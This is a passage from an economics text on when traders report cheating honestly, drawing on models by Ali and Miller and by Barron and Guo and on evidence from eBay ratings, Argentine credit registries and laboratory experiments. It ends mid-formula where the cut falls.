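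Reports matter more when a seller has many customers. With ten buyers, they raise the ratio from 0.50 to 0.76, which is about half of the total improvement. The ratio cannot exceed 10/11, however quickly the buyers talk. It is well below that here because a seller who cheats one of the ten can expect to collect about 1.6 further payments, in present value, before all the others have heard.

Very patient traders gain little from this. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, two traders who act at the same time can already sustain a ratio of 0.83. Very impatient traders gain a lot in proportion, with the ratio rising from 0.03 to 0.19, but they still trade little. A firm that is close to bankruptcy or expects to leave the market soon resembles an impatient trader, so honest reports will do little to restrain it.

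The last row of the table overstates the advantage of large markets in one respect. In the model each new buyer brings new business, so a seller with ten buyers makes five times as many sales as a seller with two. Suppose instead that a seller makes one sale a year on average, however many customers she has. With a single customer and r = 1, she can sustain a ratio of 0.5. If ten customers each buy once in ten years, bilateral enforcement sustains only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, because no single customer's business is worth much. With instant news, ostracism would bring the ratio back to 0.5. Sharing reports can thus give small customers as much power over a seller as one large customer would have, but no more.

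### Which side should go first

Sellers can deliver first instead. A seller who delivers nothing then receives no payment, so she has no reason to cheat, and the buyers are the ones who need watching. Sellers can report truthfully on buyers for the same reason that buyers could report on sellers. The price in this version falls to the seller's cost, which gives a buyer the most to lose if the sellers shun him. The limit has the same form as before, with the number of sellers in place of the number of buyers:

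c(q)/q = [Sλ − (S − 1)rv]/(r + Sλ),

where v is now the value to a guilty buyer of his chance to take goods from another seller who has not heard.

In their 2020 draft, Ali and Miller say that the better order depends on the details of the market. With ten buyers and two sellers, the ratio is about 0.76 if buyers pay first and 0.60 if sellers deliver first. Buyers should pay first in that market, because a seller who cheats risks ten relationships, while a buyer who cheats risks only two. But the traders may disagree about the order. At these limits the side that can cheat receives all the gains from trade, so each side would prefer the other to go first.

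### Using outside enforcement to secure one side

Going first can remove a trader's temptation to cheat, and so can a contract enforced by an outsider. If a court reliably makes buyers pay, a buyer gains nothing by withholding payment, even when he and the seller act at the same time. He can then report on sellers as freely as if he had paid in advance. Proposition 1 applies only if enforcement removes his temptation entirely, because a buyer who could still profit by not paying might again prefer to hide what he knows.

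Ali and Miller see this pattern in franchising. The contract typically places detailed, enforceable duties on the franchisee, who runs the local business, and few on the franchisor, which owns the brand. If courts enforce the franchisees' duties, franchisees can warn one another about a franchisor that breaks its promises. Ali and Miller also mention supply contracts that let a buyer withhold payment for goods he judges to be below the agreed standard. That right discourages the seller from delivering bad goods but leaves the buyer free to reject good ones, so other sellers would want to hear about the buyer's conduct.

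On this view, courts and gossip help each other, since the court makes one side a reliable source of news about the other. However, *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten 2012) finds that although courts and communities tend to support different kinds of deals, courts also make community enforcement less effective. That could happen in Ali and Miller's market too. A seller whom buyers shun might still find customers willing to deal with her under an enforceable contract, so she would have less to fear from a report.

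Ali and Miller assume that the outside enforcer is honest. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), ask what makes an enforcer willing to punish when punishing lowers his own payoff. In their basic model, each producer chooses a contribution x, which lowers his own payoff by x and raises every other group member's payoff by f(x). An enforcer produces nothing but can give up y of his own payoff to lower a shirking producer's payoff by g(y).

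If each unit of payoff the enforcer gives up to punish a shirker always takes at least one unit from the shirker, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish the shirker once while everyone else keeps cooperating. Everyone stops cooperating only if the enforcer fails to punish. If people also cooperated less after every offence, the enforcer would punish less, because he punishes only to keep benefiting from their contributions and would have less to protect.

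Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas for the highest contribution x* and the punishment y* that supports it are

x* = g(y*) and y* = [δ/(1 − δ)] × k × f(x*),

where k is the number of producers and δ is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. In one of their numerical examples, f(x) = 100√x, g(y) = y and δ = 0.1. With those figures, two producers and an enforcer can sustain contributions of about 494. Three producers with no enforcer can sustain only 400, even if they threaten to stop cooperating for ever.

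When punishment is less effective, the group does better to combine it with action by the community, which takes the form of ostracism if the group can exclude a single member from the benefits of cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the community's threat mainly to discipline enforcers, while Ali and Miller use it to discipline whichever side of the market the enforcers do not reach. A market could combine the two ideas by using courts to make buyers pay, reports to keep sellers honest, and the fear of losing everyone's cooperation to keep the courts working. Neither article models this whole arrangement, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave communication largely to later research.

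### Evidence from merchants, notaries and manufacturers

Ali and Miller's first example from real markets is Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, in which a merchant decided whether to trust an agent before the agent had a chance to steal. Greif assumed that merchants would pass on news of a dishonest agent, and Proposition 1 explains why they might have chosen to. This explanation fits the merchants who shunned Abūn because of what they had heard, but it fits less well with the silence Court found in the Genoese letters, since Genoese merchants who used agents would have faced much the same order of moves.

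Lending has a similar structure, because the lender hands over money before the borrower decides whether to repay. In France, lenders found borrowers through notaries, officials who drew up contracts and knew a good deal about their clients' affairs. In *The Decline of a Great Financial Intermediary*, Hoffman, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal describe how notaries raised immense sums through loans between private people until the 1930s, despite competition from banks and a thriving stock market. In an earlier book, they show that notaries helped long-distance lending grow in the nineteenth century by sharing information about borrowers' creditworthiness with one another. Ali and Miller suggest that the system worked partly because notaries, as agents for the lenders, had reason to report defaults truthfully.

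The history does not test that suggestion. As Ali and Miller say in a footnote, the historians' model treats borrowers as simply good or bad risks and assumes that notaries tell the truth about dishonest colleagues. In the model, a notary is tempted to refer a bad borrower to another notary. Notaries could therefore gain by misleading one another, which makes them a poor match for buyers who have nothing to gain by cheating. The historians also examine how the state regulated notaries and draw lessons about misconceptions in economists' reputational models. The French market is consistent with honest reporting, but something besides reputation may have kept the reports honest.

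The case with the most detail about who told whom comes from manufacturing in the American Midwest. Bernstein, in *Beyond Relational Contracts* (2015), studies large manufacturers such as John Deere and Harley-Davidson and their parts suppliers. The contracts set out in detail what a supplier must do but contain little about how the manufacturer must behave. If a supplier proposes a better design, the manufacturer may take the idea and invite other firms to bid for the work. Ali and Miller read this as a market in which sellers go first and only the buyer, the manufacturer, can gain by cheating.

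In the mid-1980s, Harley-Davidson began to build ties among its suppliers, and it set up and paid for a Supplier Council. Sixteen suppliers, chosen to represent more than 400, met four times a year for two or three days. Each asked nine to twelve others what they thought of the company's actions, so the council could hear from as many as 192 firms besides its own members. In Ali and Miller's terms, the council made sellers talk more often. In the small market in the table, going from one conversation a year to ten would raise the limit on trade from 0.56 to 0.64.

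Ali and Miller say that Harley-Davidson set up the council because it recognised the problem of one-sided temptation. Bernstein presents the council as an example of how a buyer can strengthen its commitment to treat suppliers well, but she says that Harley-Davidson wanted to spread good practice and get closer to its suppliers. She calls the network through which suppliers could warn one another an "incidental effect". Harley-Davidson may still have benefited from that network, since a company whose suppliers can easily compare notes has more to lose by cheating one of them. But Bernstein's account of the motive makes the case weaker evidence that firms deliberately design markets in the way Ali and Miller recommend.

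The interviews that Bernstein draws on show that news about manufacturers spreads. Manufacturers told interviewers that suppliers talk among themselves. One supplier said that it took cost-saving ideas to one customer but would never take them to another, where it expected its secrets to leak. It did not say whether it had learned this from its own dealings or from other suppliers. Salespeople also often change jobs and take their knowledge with them, so some news spreads without any firm deciding to report it, and a firm's incentive to hide what it knows matters less.

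Large buyers seem to take the risk to their reputation seriously. When a supplier to Apple went bankrupt, one of the supplier's executives accused Apple in a court filing of systematically mistreating suppliers. Apple asked the court to seal the filing and argued that such statements would make it harder to deal with other suppliers. This shows that Apple expected suppliers to act on an accusation, which they might do even if it were false.

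It is harder to tell how accurate the reports are. Bernstein notes that people tend to slant gossip towards what they think the listener already believes. Researchers have documented this inside firms, but it is less clear how often it happens between firms. She adds that a report can be useful even if the listener only half trusts it, because it may lead him to look into a firm before dealing with it. In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, a single accusation makes a trader an outcast, so real firms that check first are using reports more cautiously than the traders in the model.

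The Midwestern market is also less one-sided than Ali and Miller's reading suggests. The contracts spell out the suppliers' duties, but Bernstein argues that neither side expects to enforce those duties in court, and that a manufacturer that sued would not recover its full losses. Suppliers behave well largely because the manufacturer inspects their work and can take its business elsewhere, but they can still gain by cutting corners or refusing an inspection. News about suppliers circulates too, because buyers ask one another for references. Deere, Harley-Davidson and Ingersoll Rand share 13 suppliers, and Deere and Harley-Davidson share ten more.

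Under Ali and Miller's theory, we would expect less honest reporting in a market where both sides can cheat. Bernstein explains why buyers share what they know by pointing to their purchasing managers' incentives. A manufacturer has no strong reason to warn other manufacturers about a bad supplier, but its purchasing managers earn more if they choose good suppliers, so they have reason to exchange accurate information with their counterparts at other firms. The manager who reports is therefore not quite the same party as the manufacturer that might cheat, and his pay gives him a reason to be truthful that the indifferent buyer in Ali and Miller's model lacks.

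Bernstein found no quantitative studies of how networks affect contracts in this market, but she reports one from biotechnology. Robinson and Stuart studied alliances in which a large drug company pays a smaller firm to do research, often taking equity in the smaller firm as protection against bad behaviour. They found that drug companies took less equity when either firm had many well-connected partners, or when the two were only a few links apart in the network of past alliances. Other contract scholars doubt that reputation explains this, because most drug projects fail through bad luck and outsiders can rarely see whether a partner behaved badly. Bernstein replies that partners can tell others how a firm behaved as well as whether the project succeeded.

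The biotechnology result suggests that firms need fewer formal safeguards where news can spread, which is what Ali and Miller's benchmark predicts. It does not measure whether anyone told the truth, and neither do the histories of merchants and notaries. The franchising example shows only that contracts sometimes bind one side more tightly than the other. The Midwestern interviews come closest to showing honest reporting, because people in the market say that news of bad treatment gets around. The interviews do not show why anyone passes the news on, and the account of the purchasing managers' motives is Bernstein's own. A stronger test would compare reports from the same market before and after one side lost its chance to cheat, and eBay nearly provided one when it changed how buyers paid.

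## Why a reporter may still lie or keep quiet

eBay buyers normally paid before the seller shipped anything, so sellers had far more scope to cheat than buyers did. In theory, that should have left buyers free to report bad sellers honestly, yet many kept quiet or gave a bad seller a good rating. Ali and Miller trace eBay's unreliable ratings to the time before buyers paid through PayPal, when either side could cheat. But Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found distorted ratings in data from 2006 and 2007, when the worry was already mostly about sellers. Having buyers pay first was not enough.

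A cheated buyer in Ali and Miller's equilibrium is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a small gain from lying or keeping quiet can lead the buyer to do so.

### Paying people to report

In the earlier market example, Sara cheated Bob over goods worth 16. If warning Dan would take Bob time worth 1 and bring him nothing in return, Bob keeps quiet. A reward of 1 would make him indifferent again, and a larger one would make him want to speak. Dan could offer a little more than 1 and still be better off, because if nobody else is going to warn him, he can expect to lose 16 to Sara at their next meeting. That loss has a present value of 8 when they meet once a year and r = 1.

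The difficulty is that Dan cannot tell a true accusation from a false one. If he pays 2 for each name, Bob can earn 1 by accusing Tess, who has done nothing wrong. Dan might therefore pay only when something later confirms the accusation. Let h be the chance of confirmation if the accusation is true, l the chance if it is false, k the cost of reporting, and g anything else Bob gains by keeping quiet about a real cheat. A reward of m gets him to report real cheats without inventing others if

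hm ≥ k + g and lm ≤ k.

The smallest reward that works is (k + g)/h, and it works only if l/h is no greater than k/(k + g). If nobody can check anything, Dan has to pay for every accusation, so h and l are both 1. The only reward that works when g is zero is then exactly k, which Dan would have to know. If g is positive, no reward works, because any payment large enough to make Bob report Sara would also make him accuse Tess.

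A marketplace could instead pay the same amount for every report, good or bad. If it took 1 from each price of 16 to do this, sellers would keep 15, and the highest cost they would bear would fall from 9 to about 8.4. Buyers would have no reason to prefer one kind of report to the other, which restores the indifference in Ali and Miller's equilibrium, but an equal payment cannot outweigh a positive g.

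Another customer's report can sometimes serve as the check. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, describe payments that depend on both a client's report and the report of another client of the same provider. These payments can cover the cost of reporting and outweigh a motive to lie. They work because a client who gets bad service has reason to expect others will get it too. If that client puts the chance of a matching complaint at 0.6 and a satisfied client puts it at 0.2, then with k = 1 and g = 0.5, any reward between 2.5 and 5 for a matching complaint would satisfy both conditions.

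This method suits a web service that runs the same program for everyone. Jurca and Faltings warn that it may fail when the provider decides how much effort to make for each client, as a barber does. A barber can give one customer a careless shave and the next a good one, so the first customer's experience may not help predict the second's. In the formula, l would then equal h. A seller who can cheat may likewise treat each customer differently. In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, a guilty seller cheats every buyer she can, which would make buyers' experiences alike, but a real seller might cheat only the customers she expects to keep quiet.

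For such markets, Jurca and Faltings propose that the provider speak first. He can admit a failure and refund the client. If he claims that the service was good and the client disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the provider gets a bad report and the client pays a small fine. In one equilibrium, if future business is valuable enough, providers make an effort and admit accidental failures, because an unsatisfied client would leave for good. In other equilibria, clients put up with some cheating because complaining would cost them the fine. A client can escape this by complaining whenever she is cheated until the provider learns that she always will, so the cost of building that reputation limits how much cheating goes unreported.

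Many people report without payment, even though it takes a little time. In Bolton and colleagues' eBay data, about 70 per cent of buyers and sellers left ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, sellers who answered a small survey put the figure at about 41 per cent. These figures include all ratings, not just honest complaints.

### Retaliation on eBay

On eBay, the threat of retaliation by the seller deterred buyers from leaving bad reviews more than the effort of writing them did. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating at once, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a negative one with a negative one. That rating counted against the buyer's feedback score, which was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively.

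Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. Both sides left a rating in 64 per cent of sales, compared with about 49 per cent if they had decided independently. Sellers left a rating 87 per cent of the time when the buyer had already done so and 51 per cent when the buyer had not. The correlation between the content of the two ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

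When the buyer and seller both left bad ratings, the seller had rated second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who answered a buyer's negative rating with their own typically did so within a day. Some were probably just angry, but sellers also had strategic reasons to retaliate. Later buyers could see that a seller had retaliated, and the seller's rating gave them something to bargain with, because the two traders could agree to withdraw their ratings.

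Buyers seem to have responded by keeping quiet. About two-thirds of eBay users with any ratings had a perfect record, but Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 per cent of transactions. That estimate depends on assumptions about what a missing rating means, but the timing of sellers' ratings is hard to explain without retaliation.

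Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay, considered two remedies. The site could hide both ratings until each trader had submitted one or the deadline had passed, or it could let buyers leave an additional score that sellers could not answer. Either change might lead to fewer good deals being recorded, because sellers often promised buyers a positive rating in exchange for one, and without that exchange fewer people might bother to leave ratings.

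When the freelance programming site RentACoder switched to blind ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian site with blind ratings, 18.7 per cent of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn, compared with 1.4 per cent on eBay's American site. Brazil's post and payment systems may explain part of that gap.

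eBay added the buyers' score in May 2007. Buyers could give one to five stars for the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges, and eBay published only averages of at least ten ratings. A year later it went further and barred sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. In announcing the change, eBay said that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers.

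Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users before and after the ban. They measured service by star ratings, which buyers could already give without fear, so a rise should reflect better treatment and not just a change in which buyers were willing to criticize sellers. The average rose from 4.706 to 4.764, which would have moved a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median scores improved by 0.090, about three times as much as the others. The measure assumes that buyers' standards stayed the same, which Klein and colleagues think likely because eBay explains in words what each star means. It also assumes that the mix of buyers who leave ratings stayed the same, which they support by showing that the number of ratings changed little.

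The improvement could mean that sellers behaved better or that bad sellers left. Klein and colleagues found no increase in exits after the ban and concluded that sellers had changed their behaviour. Most complaints in an earlier sample concerned things a seller could fix with little effort, such as poor communication. But Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49 to 77 per cent of the improvement after the same reform to bad sellers leaving or losing market share.

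Klein and colleagues' own figures are somewhat consistent with that view. After the ban, the number of star ratings that low-scoring sellers received gradually fell, while the number for high-scoring sellers held steady. On either account, the market improved once buyers could complain without being punished. Ostracism could work in both ways, by deterring some sellers and taking business away from the rest.

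### Hiding who complained

A marketplace cannot always stop an accused seller from retaliating, since the seller may be able to harm the buyer elsewhere. Hiding who complained can make retaliation harder, but a seller who is punished soon after cheating one customer can easily guess. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study how an authority should use reports it cannot verify when the accused can threaten whoever reports them. If the authority reacts too readily to reports, the accused can infer from its actions who reported, and people stop reporting.

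Suppose that Sara threatens to harm Bob if the marketplace ever inspects her, and that she would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If the marketplace inspects her only after Bob complains, she loses nothing by making the threat as long as he keeps quiet. Now suppose the marketplace also has a 30 per cent chance of inspecting her when he hasn't complained. She cannot tell from an inspection whether he complained, so to keep up the threat she has to harm him after any inspection, and she loses 1.5 on average even if he keeps quiet. She may then drop the threat. The marketplace must still inspect more often after a complaint, or Bob's report would have no effect.

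A drawback of this protection is that honest sellers face inspections too. Inspecting them at random may do little harm, but shunning them at random would reduce the future business that keeps them honest. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whom to investigate than whom to shun. It also works best where sellers have many customers, because in a market with two buyers, Sara knows that any complaint about her treatment of Bob began with Bob.

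eBay's averages of ten or more ratings protected buyers more simply, by mixing many reports together. But pooling can fail when the penalty is severe. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model an offender with several possible victims who fear retaliation. If a court convicts when the accusations together suggest that he committed at least one offence, and the punishment is harsh, the reports can become almost worthless.

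Because of how the offender chooses victims, someone who has been harmed can infer that others probably have not been. A real victim therefore expects little support from other witnesses and hesitates to speak, while someone with no complaint has more reason to expect other accusations and may join in. Permanent ostracism is also a harsh punishment, so a market that waits for several complaints before shunning anyone could have the same problem if sellers choose their victims one at a time.

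### Lenders who compete for borrowers

Reporters may also want to mislead the people they are supposed to warn. In Ali and Miller's model, lenders could report honestly on borrowers, but it leaves out competition between lenders for good borrowers. A bank that tells its rivals which customers are reliable may lose those customers to a better offer.

*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) uses Argentina's credit registry to study what banks do about this. Banks had to send the central bank a rating for every borrower, from 1 for the safest to 5. Until 1998, the central bank passed these on to other lenders only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 or was in default. In April 1998 it announced that CD-ROMs would make it cheap to share ratings for the rest, about 540,000 borrowers, and it began sharing them in July. Between those dates, banks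 knew that rivals would see their ratings of these borrowers but could not yet see their rivals' ratings, so any sudden change in that period was not a response to what other banks had reported.

Giannetti and colleagues compared borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000 with similar borrowers who owed $200,000 to $250,000 and whose ratings were already public. Among borrowers with only one lender, banks lowered the ratings of 3.5 per cent of the first group from 1 to 2 before sharing began, against 0.25 per cent of the second. Local banks, which tend to know their customers better than outsiders do, made the downgrades. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it fits the other results. Banks were more likely to mark down borrowers whom outsiders found hard to judge and those in areas with more competing branches.

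A lower rating made a borrower look much riskier to other lenders. Before the reform, 21 per cent of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6 per cent of those rated 1. When sharing began, borrowers with a single lender and the top rating found it easier to get loans elsewhere, but those whom their banks had marked down did not, so the false reports had helped the banks keep their customers.

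Reporting in Argentina was compulsory, which shows that forcing people to report does not make their reports honest. But banks had discretion mainly over whether to rate a borrower 1 or 2, which reflected a loan officer's opinion. Ratings of 3 and above largely followed from late payments, seized collateral or bankruptcy. Ostracism requires only knowing whether a borrower has failed to pay, and banks had much less room to distort that. When competitors have to report on the same people, asking for events that someone can check is safer than asking for general opinions.

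Banks can also choose not to join a voluntary scheme. Sharing reduces the risk of lending to a bad borrower but increases competition, and Giannetti and colleagues note that lenders set up private bureaus only when the first effect is worth more to them. The information itself can be a reward for joining. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2016), in *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*, studied a credit bureau for business lending in the United States. Lenders used it to enter new markets, and they did not adjust their lending to what other members shared until they had joined themselves. Access to other members' reports thus gives a lender a reason to join without a cash payment, though it does not by itself give a member a reason to report accurately.

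Competition can also affect the side that delivers second. Tess might falsely accuse Sara to win her customers. Ali and Miller suggest that buyers could then listen only to other buyers. News would spread more slowly, so the limit on trade would fall, but by their formula the loss is small in the markets considered earlier. With two buyers and two sellers, the highest ratio of cost to value falls from 0.563 to 0.556. With ten buyers it falls from about 0.764 to 0.758, because buyers tell one another most of the news anyway. This remedy doesn't help lenders, because the reports they need come from their rivals.

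### Reporters who also sell

Ali and Miller's result depends on the reporter never being tempted to cheat. If people buy on some days and sell on others, Bob again has his old motive to stay silent, even when buyers always pay first.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol trade in pairs. Each pair meets twice a year on average, and a coin toss decides who sells. Goods are worth 16 and cost 9 to supply, so each deal creates a gain of 7. Whatever the price, a trader gets half of that gain on average, because he is as likely to buy as to sell. With r = 1, each partner's future business is worth 2 × 3.5, or 7. If news travels quickly, Bob will deliver when he sells to Carol, because cheating would save him 9 but lose him 14 in future business with Ann and Carol.

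Suppose Ann has cheated Bob. If he tells Carol and they both shun Ann, he has only Carol's business to lose, which is worth 7. Carol knows he would rather keep the 9, so she will not pay him for such expensive goods. If he says nothing, she pays as usual, and he can take her money and deliver nothing. Reporting Ann makes Bob less trustworthy as a seller, even though he was only a buyer when she cheated him.

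People on eBay often both bought and sold. In one of Bolton and colleagues' samples, about 65 per cent of traders had done each at least once, and half had done each at least five times. This made retaliation more effective, because eBay combined the ratings people earned in both roles. A bad rating given to a buyer in revenge would also count against him when he sold.

Separate scores for buying and selling would weaken the threat of retaliation, but Bob would still have a reason to hide what Ann did from Carol. Reporting it would reveal that he has lost business, and Carol would want to know that however she kept his score. A market could instead rely on reports from people who only buy, or use enforceable contracts to secure deliveries from those who do both. On eBay, a typical trader could sell to so many strangers that losing one partner barely changed how much business he had at stake.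 People who both buy and sell are therefore likely to have a stronger motive to keep quiet in small groups whose members depend heavily on each other.

### Cheats worth keeping as customers

A report is useful only if someone acts on it. In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, a known cheat delivers nothing, so a buyer loses nothing by refusing to deal with her. Real cheats are often more selective. A seller may cheat strangers but treat regular customers well, or usually deliver but occasionally cheat.

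If goods are worth 16 to a buyer and the price is 14, he comes out ahead on average as long as the seller delivers more than seven times in eight. He would therefore keep dealing with a seller known to cheat one time in ten. At a price of 16 he would refuse, because even a slight risk of being cheated would make the deal a loss. Leaving buyers a share of the gains did not affect their honesty as reporters, but it means they lose that share when they shun a seller.

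Buyers lose less by shunning a seller when they can buy from someone else. In Jurca and Faltings's model, clients can leave for a completely trustworthy provider who charges more. Suppose the ordinary price is 14, the trustworthy provider charges 10 per cent more, and a client values good service at 16. She would tolerate a failure rate of just under 9 per cent before switching, compared with 12.5 per cent if she had no alternative. Competition among sellers therefore makes buyers more willing to act on reports, although it also makes sellers' reports about each other less reliable.

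The same problem arises when suppliers deliver before being paid and have to monitor their customers. A customer who has cheated someone else may still pay this supplier on time. If the supplier makes a profit of 2 a year from him and discounts the future at 10 per cent, never serving him again would cost 20. The supplier has little reason to do that unless he expects to be cheated next, as Greif's merchants did when an agent had a bad reputation.

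A group could threaten to treat anyone who deals with a known cheat as a cheat too. The supplier would then lose his other business if he served the bad customer, so he might give up the 20. But somebody would need a reason to report the supplier. It may be easier to shorten the ban or let the offender make amends, so that the supplier loses less by refusing the offender's business.

Someone who still does business with the cheat may not want others to shun him. The Argentine banks had this problem with weak borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. If one bank reported bad news, the others might withdraw their loans, leaving the borrower less able to repay anyone. Before sharing began, banks raised the ratings of 2.9 per cent of such borrowers in Giannetti and colleagues' lower-debt group, while ratings in the comparison group barely changed, a difference significant at the 5 per cent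 level. Unlike the downgrades, these upgrades came from banks of all kinds, because a bank doesn't need special knowledge of a borrower to fear that other lenders will withdraw their loans.

For reporters in this position, g in the earlier formula is positive and may be very large. A bank that could lose an entire loan would need a much bigger reward than the effort of filling in a form would justify. It would be more willing to report if it held good collateral or had already recovered its money, but by then the warning might come too late for others.

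### Voluntary reports in the laboratory

Field data cannot show exactly how a seller behaved or how much a buyer lost, so Bolton and colleagues tested their two remedies in a laboratory market in April 2007, with 192 students who played 60 rounds. In each round, one seller held an auction with three bidders. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality between 0 and 100 per cent. Only sellers could cheat, so any bad rating they gave a buyer had to be retaliation.

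Leaving a rating was voluntary and cost 1 unit of the laboratory's currency, while goods were worth between 100 and 300. Later bidders saw a seller's record automatically. Each student sold in two rounds out of every eight, and in the open system a single score covered both buying and selling, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return that would hurt him when he sold. The experiment thus included a cost of reporting, retaliation and changing roles, all of which Ali and Miller's model leaves out.

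| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus a score only buyers could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Change in efficiency compared with open ratings | – | +16%, not significant | +27%, significant |

Purely selfish students who expected everyone else to be selfish would have left no ratings, because ratings cost money and the game had a fixed end. Most buyers left ratings anyway, but they did not always say what they thought. When quality was between 40 and 99 per cent, buyers gave harsher ratings under either new system than under the open one. Very bad sellers received negative ratings under all three systems, so the fear of retaliation mainly protected mediocre sellers.

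With open ratings, efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that the students achieved, was only 47 per cent. The score that only buyers could give raised both quality and prices. Blind ratings may have helped too, but eight independent groups for each system were too few to be sure. In every version, quality and prices collapsed towards the end, when a good record was about to become worthless. As the theory of repeated games would predict, honest ratings worked only while sellers had future sales to lose.

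Another experiment suggests how people act when their choice doesn't affect their own pay. In *Talking Behind Your Back*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018) put students into teams of three for eight rounds. Each had 10 units and could invest them in a joint project, which multiplied the total by 1.8. Each then divided a third of the proceeds between the other two members and could keep none of it. Like the cheated buyer in Ali and Miller's equilibrium, a member gained nothing in that round by being either fair or unfair.

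An earlier experiment with the same game found that people divided the money fairly about 90 percent of the time when nobody could talk. Abbink and colleagues then let two of the three members chat privately for free. The pair did so more than 95 percent of the time, and about half the time they gave the third member nothing. By the last round, the third member was investing less than a fifth of her money. The pair had no lasting reason to shut her out, since each could expect 18 whether they did so or all three invested.

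These chats were about how to divide money, not about who had cheated in the past, so the experiment does not test gossip directly. It does show that indifference cannot be relied on to make people treat an absent person honestly. People who might be fair out of habit can stop being fair when a private conversation gives them an ally.

The pair treated the third member more fairly when allowed to write messages she could read, and she invested more, especially when she could reply. But the pair still talked in private more than 60 per cent of the time, and some openly encouraged her to invest while privately agreeing to keep everything for themselves. Letting accused people see and answer reports about them may therefore make the reports fairer, but on eBay this openness let sellers take revenge.

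## Threats to make a false report

A buyer on eBay might not report a seller for fear of revenge. But someone whose report can ruin a trader can also extort her, by breaking his own side of the deal and threatening to call her a cheat unless she rewards him anyway. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that such threats can destroy cooperation completely, even when only one side is tempted to withhold what it owes.

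### A client and her contractors

Daniel Barron and Yingni Guo, economists at Northwestern University, model a long-lived principal who deals with a series of agents, each of whom she meets once. Suppose Petra hires a new contractor every year. He works first, and she then decides what to pay him. Nobody else sees the work or the payment, but at the end of the year he sends a message that every later contractor reads. Only Petra can gain in the short run by cheating, because she can refuse to pay a contractor who has done nothing.

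In an invented example, a job is worth 20 to Petra and costs the contractor 10 in effort. He either does it or does nothing, whereas Barron and Guo let effort vary continuously, but the argument is the same. A payoff next year is worth 0.8 of the same payoff today, so a profit of 10 in every future year is worth 40 today (10 × 0.8/0.2).

Without threats, the arrangement works. Each contractor does the job, Petra pays him 10, and he reports that she paid. If she refused, he would report that, and later contractors would do nothing for her, so she would save 10 but lose 40. A contractor who had done nothing would send the same message whatever she paid, so she would pay him nothing.

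Barron and Guo then let the contractor make a threat when he chooses his effort. The threat specifies which message he will send for each amount Petra might pay. Petra hears the threat but later contractors don't, and he cannot go back on it.

A contractor can now do no work and threaten to report Petra as a cheat unless she pays him 9. She pays, because a bad report would cost her 40. He makes a profit of 9, while an honest contractor makes no profit because he receives 10 for work that costs him 10.

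Softer punishment does not help. Suppose later contractors forgave Petra often enough that a bad report cost her only 10, just enough to make her pay for real work. An idle contractor could still demand 9 and get it. Paying honest contractors more does not help either, because an idle contractor can always demand slightly less than an honest one gets.

So no contractor works. Petra then has no future profit to lose, so threats no longer work on her and she pays nobody. Barron and Guo prove that every equilibrium of this model has no effort and no pay in any period, however patient the principal is. Nobody collects any extortion money, because the opportunity to extort prevents the trade that would have funded it.

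### Leverage

Barron and Guo call the harshest punishment that an agent can set off with a message his leverage. It is

L = [δ/(1 − δ)] × (Π₁ − Π₀),

where δ is the value today of one unit of payoff next period, and Π₁ and Π₀ are the principal's average payoffs per period after the message that is best for her and the one that is worst. In the example, L is 4 × (10 − 0), or 40.

The principal will pay an agent up to L. If agents cannot extort her, more leverage is always useful because it lets her promise more for better work. If agents can extort her, an agent collects roughly L whether or not he works, so he has a reason to work only if working gives him more leverage than idling.

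Some natural remedies fail because they leave the two equal. Barron and Guo's 2019 draft considers a right of reply, in which Petra can tell later contractors that she was a victim of extortion. If this claim reduced her punishment, she would also make it after cheating an honest contractor, so later contractors would learn nothing from it. Paying part of the fee in advance also fails, because the contractor can still idle and then threaten her.

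The draft even lets a contractor promise, in return for an advance payment, not to extort anything later. He then asks for the full value of his work. This leaves Petra with no profit, so she has nothing to lose from a bad report and no reason to fear one.

### Investigating the reporter's work

Investigating whether the contractor did the work can help. Suppose an investigator examines each job after Petra has paid, and later contractors act on a complaint only if he finds that the work was done. If he never makes a mistake, an idle contractor has no leverage, and the draft shows that cooperation can be fully restored.

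If the investigator sometimes errs, an idle contractor keeps some leverage. Say he gives credit to 80 per cent of contractors who worked and 20 per cent of those who didn't. Let L now be the cost to Petra of a complaint from someone who gets credit. She decides what to pay before she knows the finding, so a contractor who works can demand 0.8L and an idle one can demand 0.2L. He works if

0.8L − 10 ≥ 0.2L,

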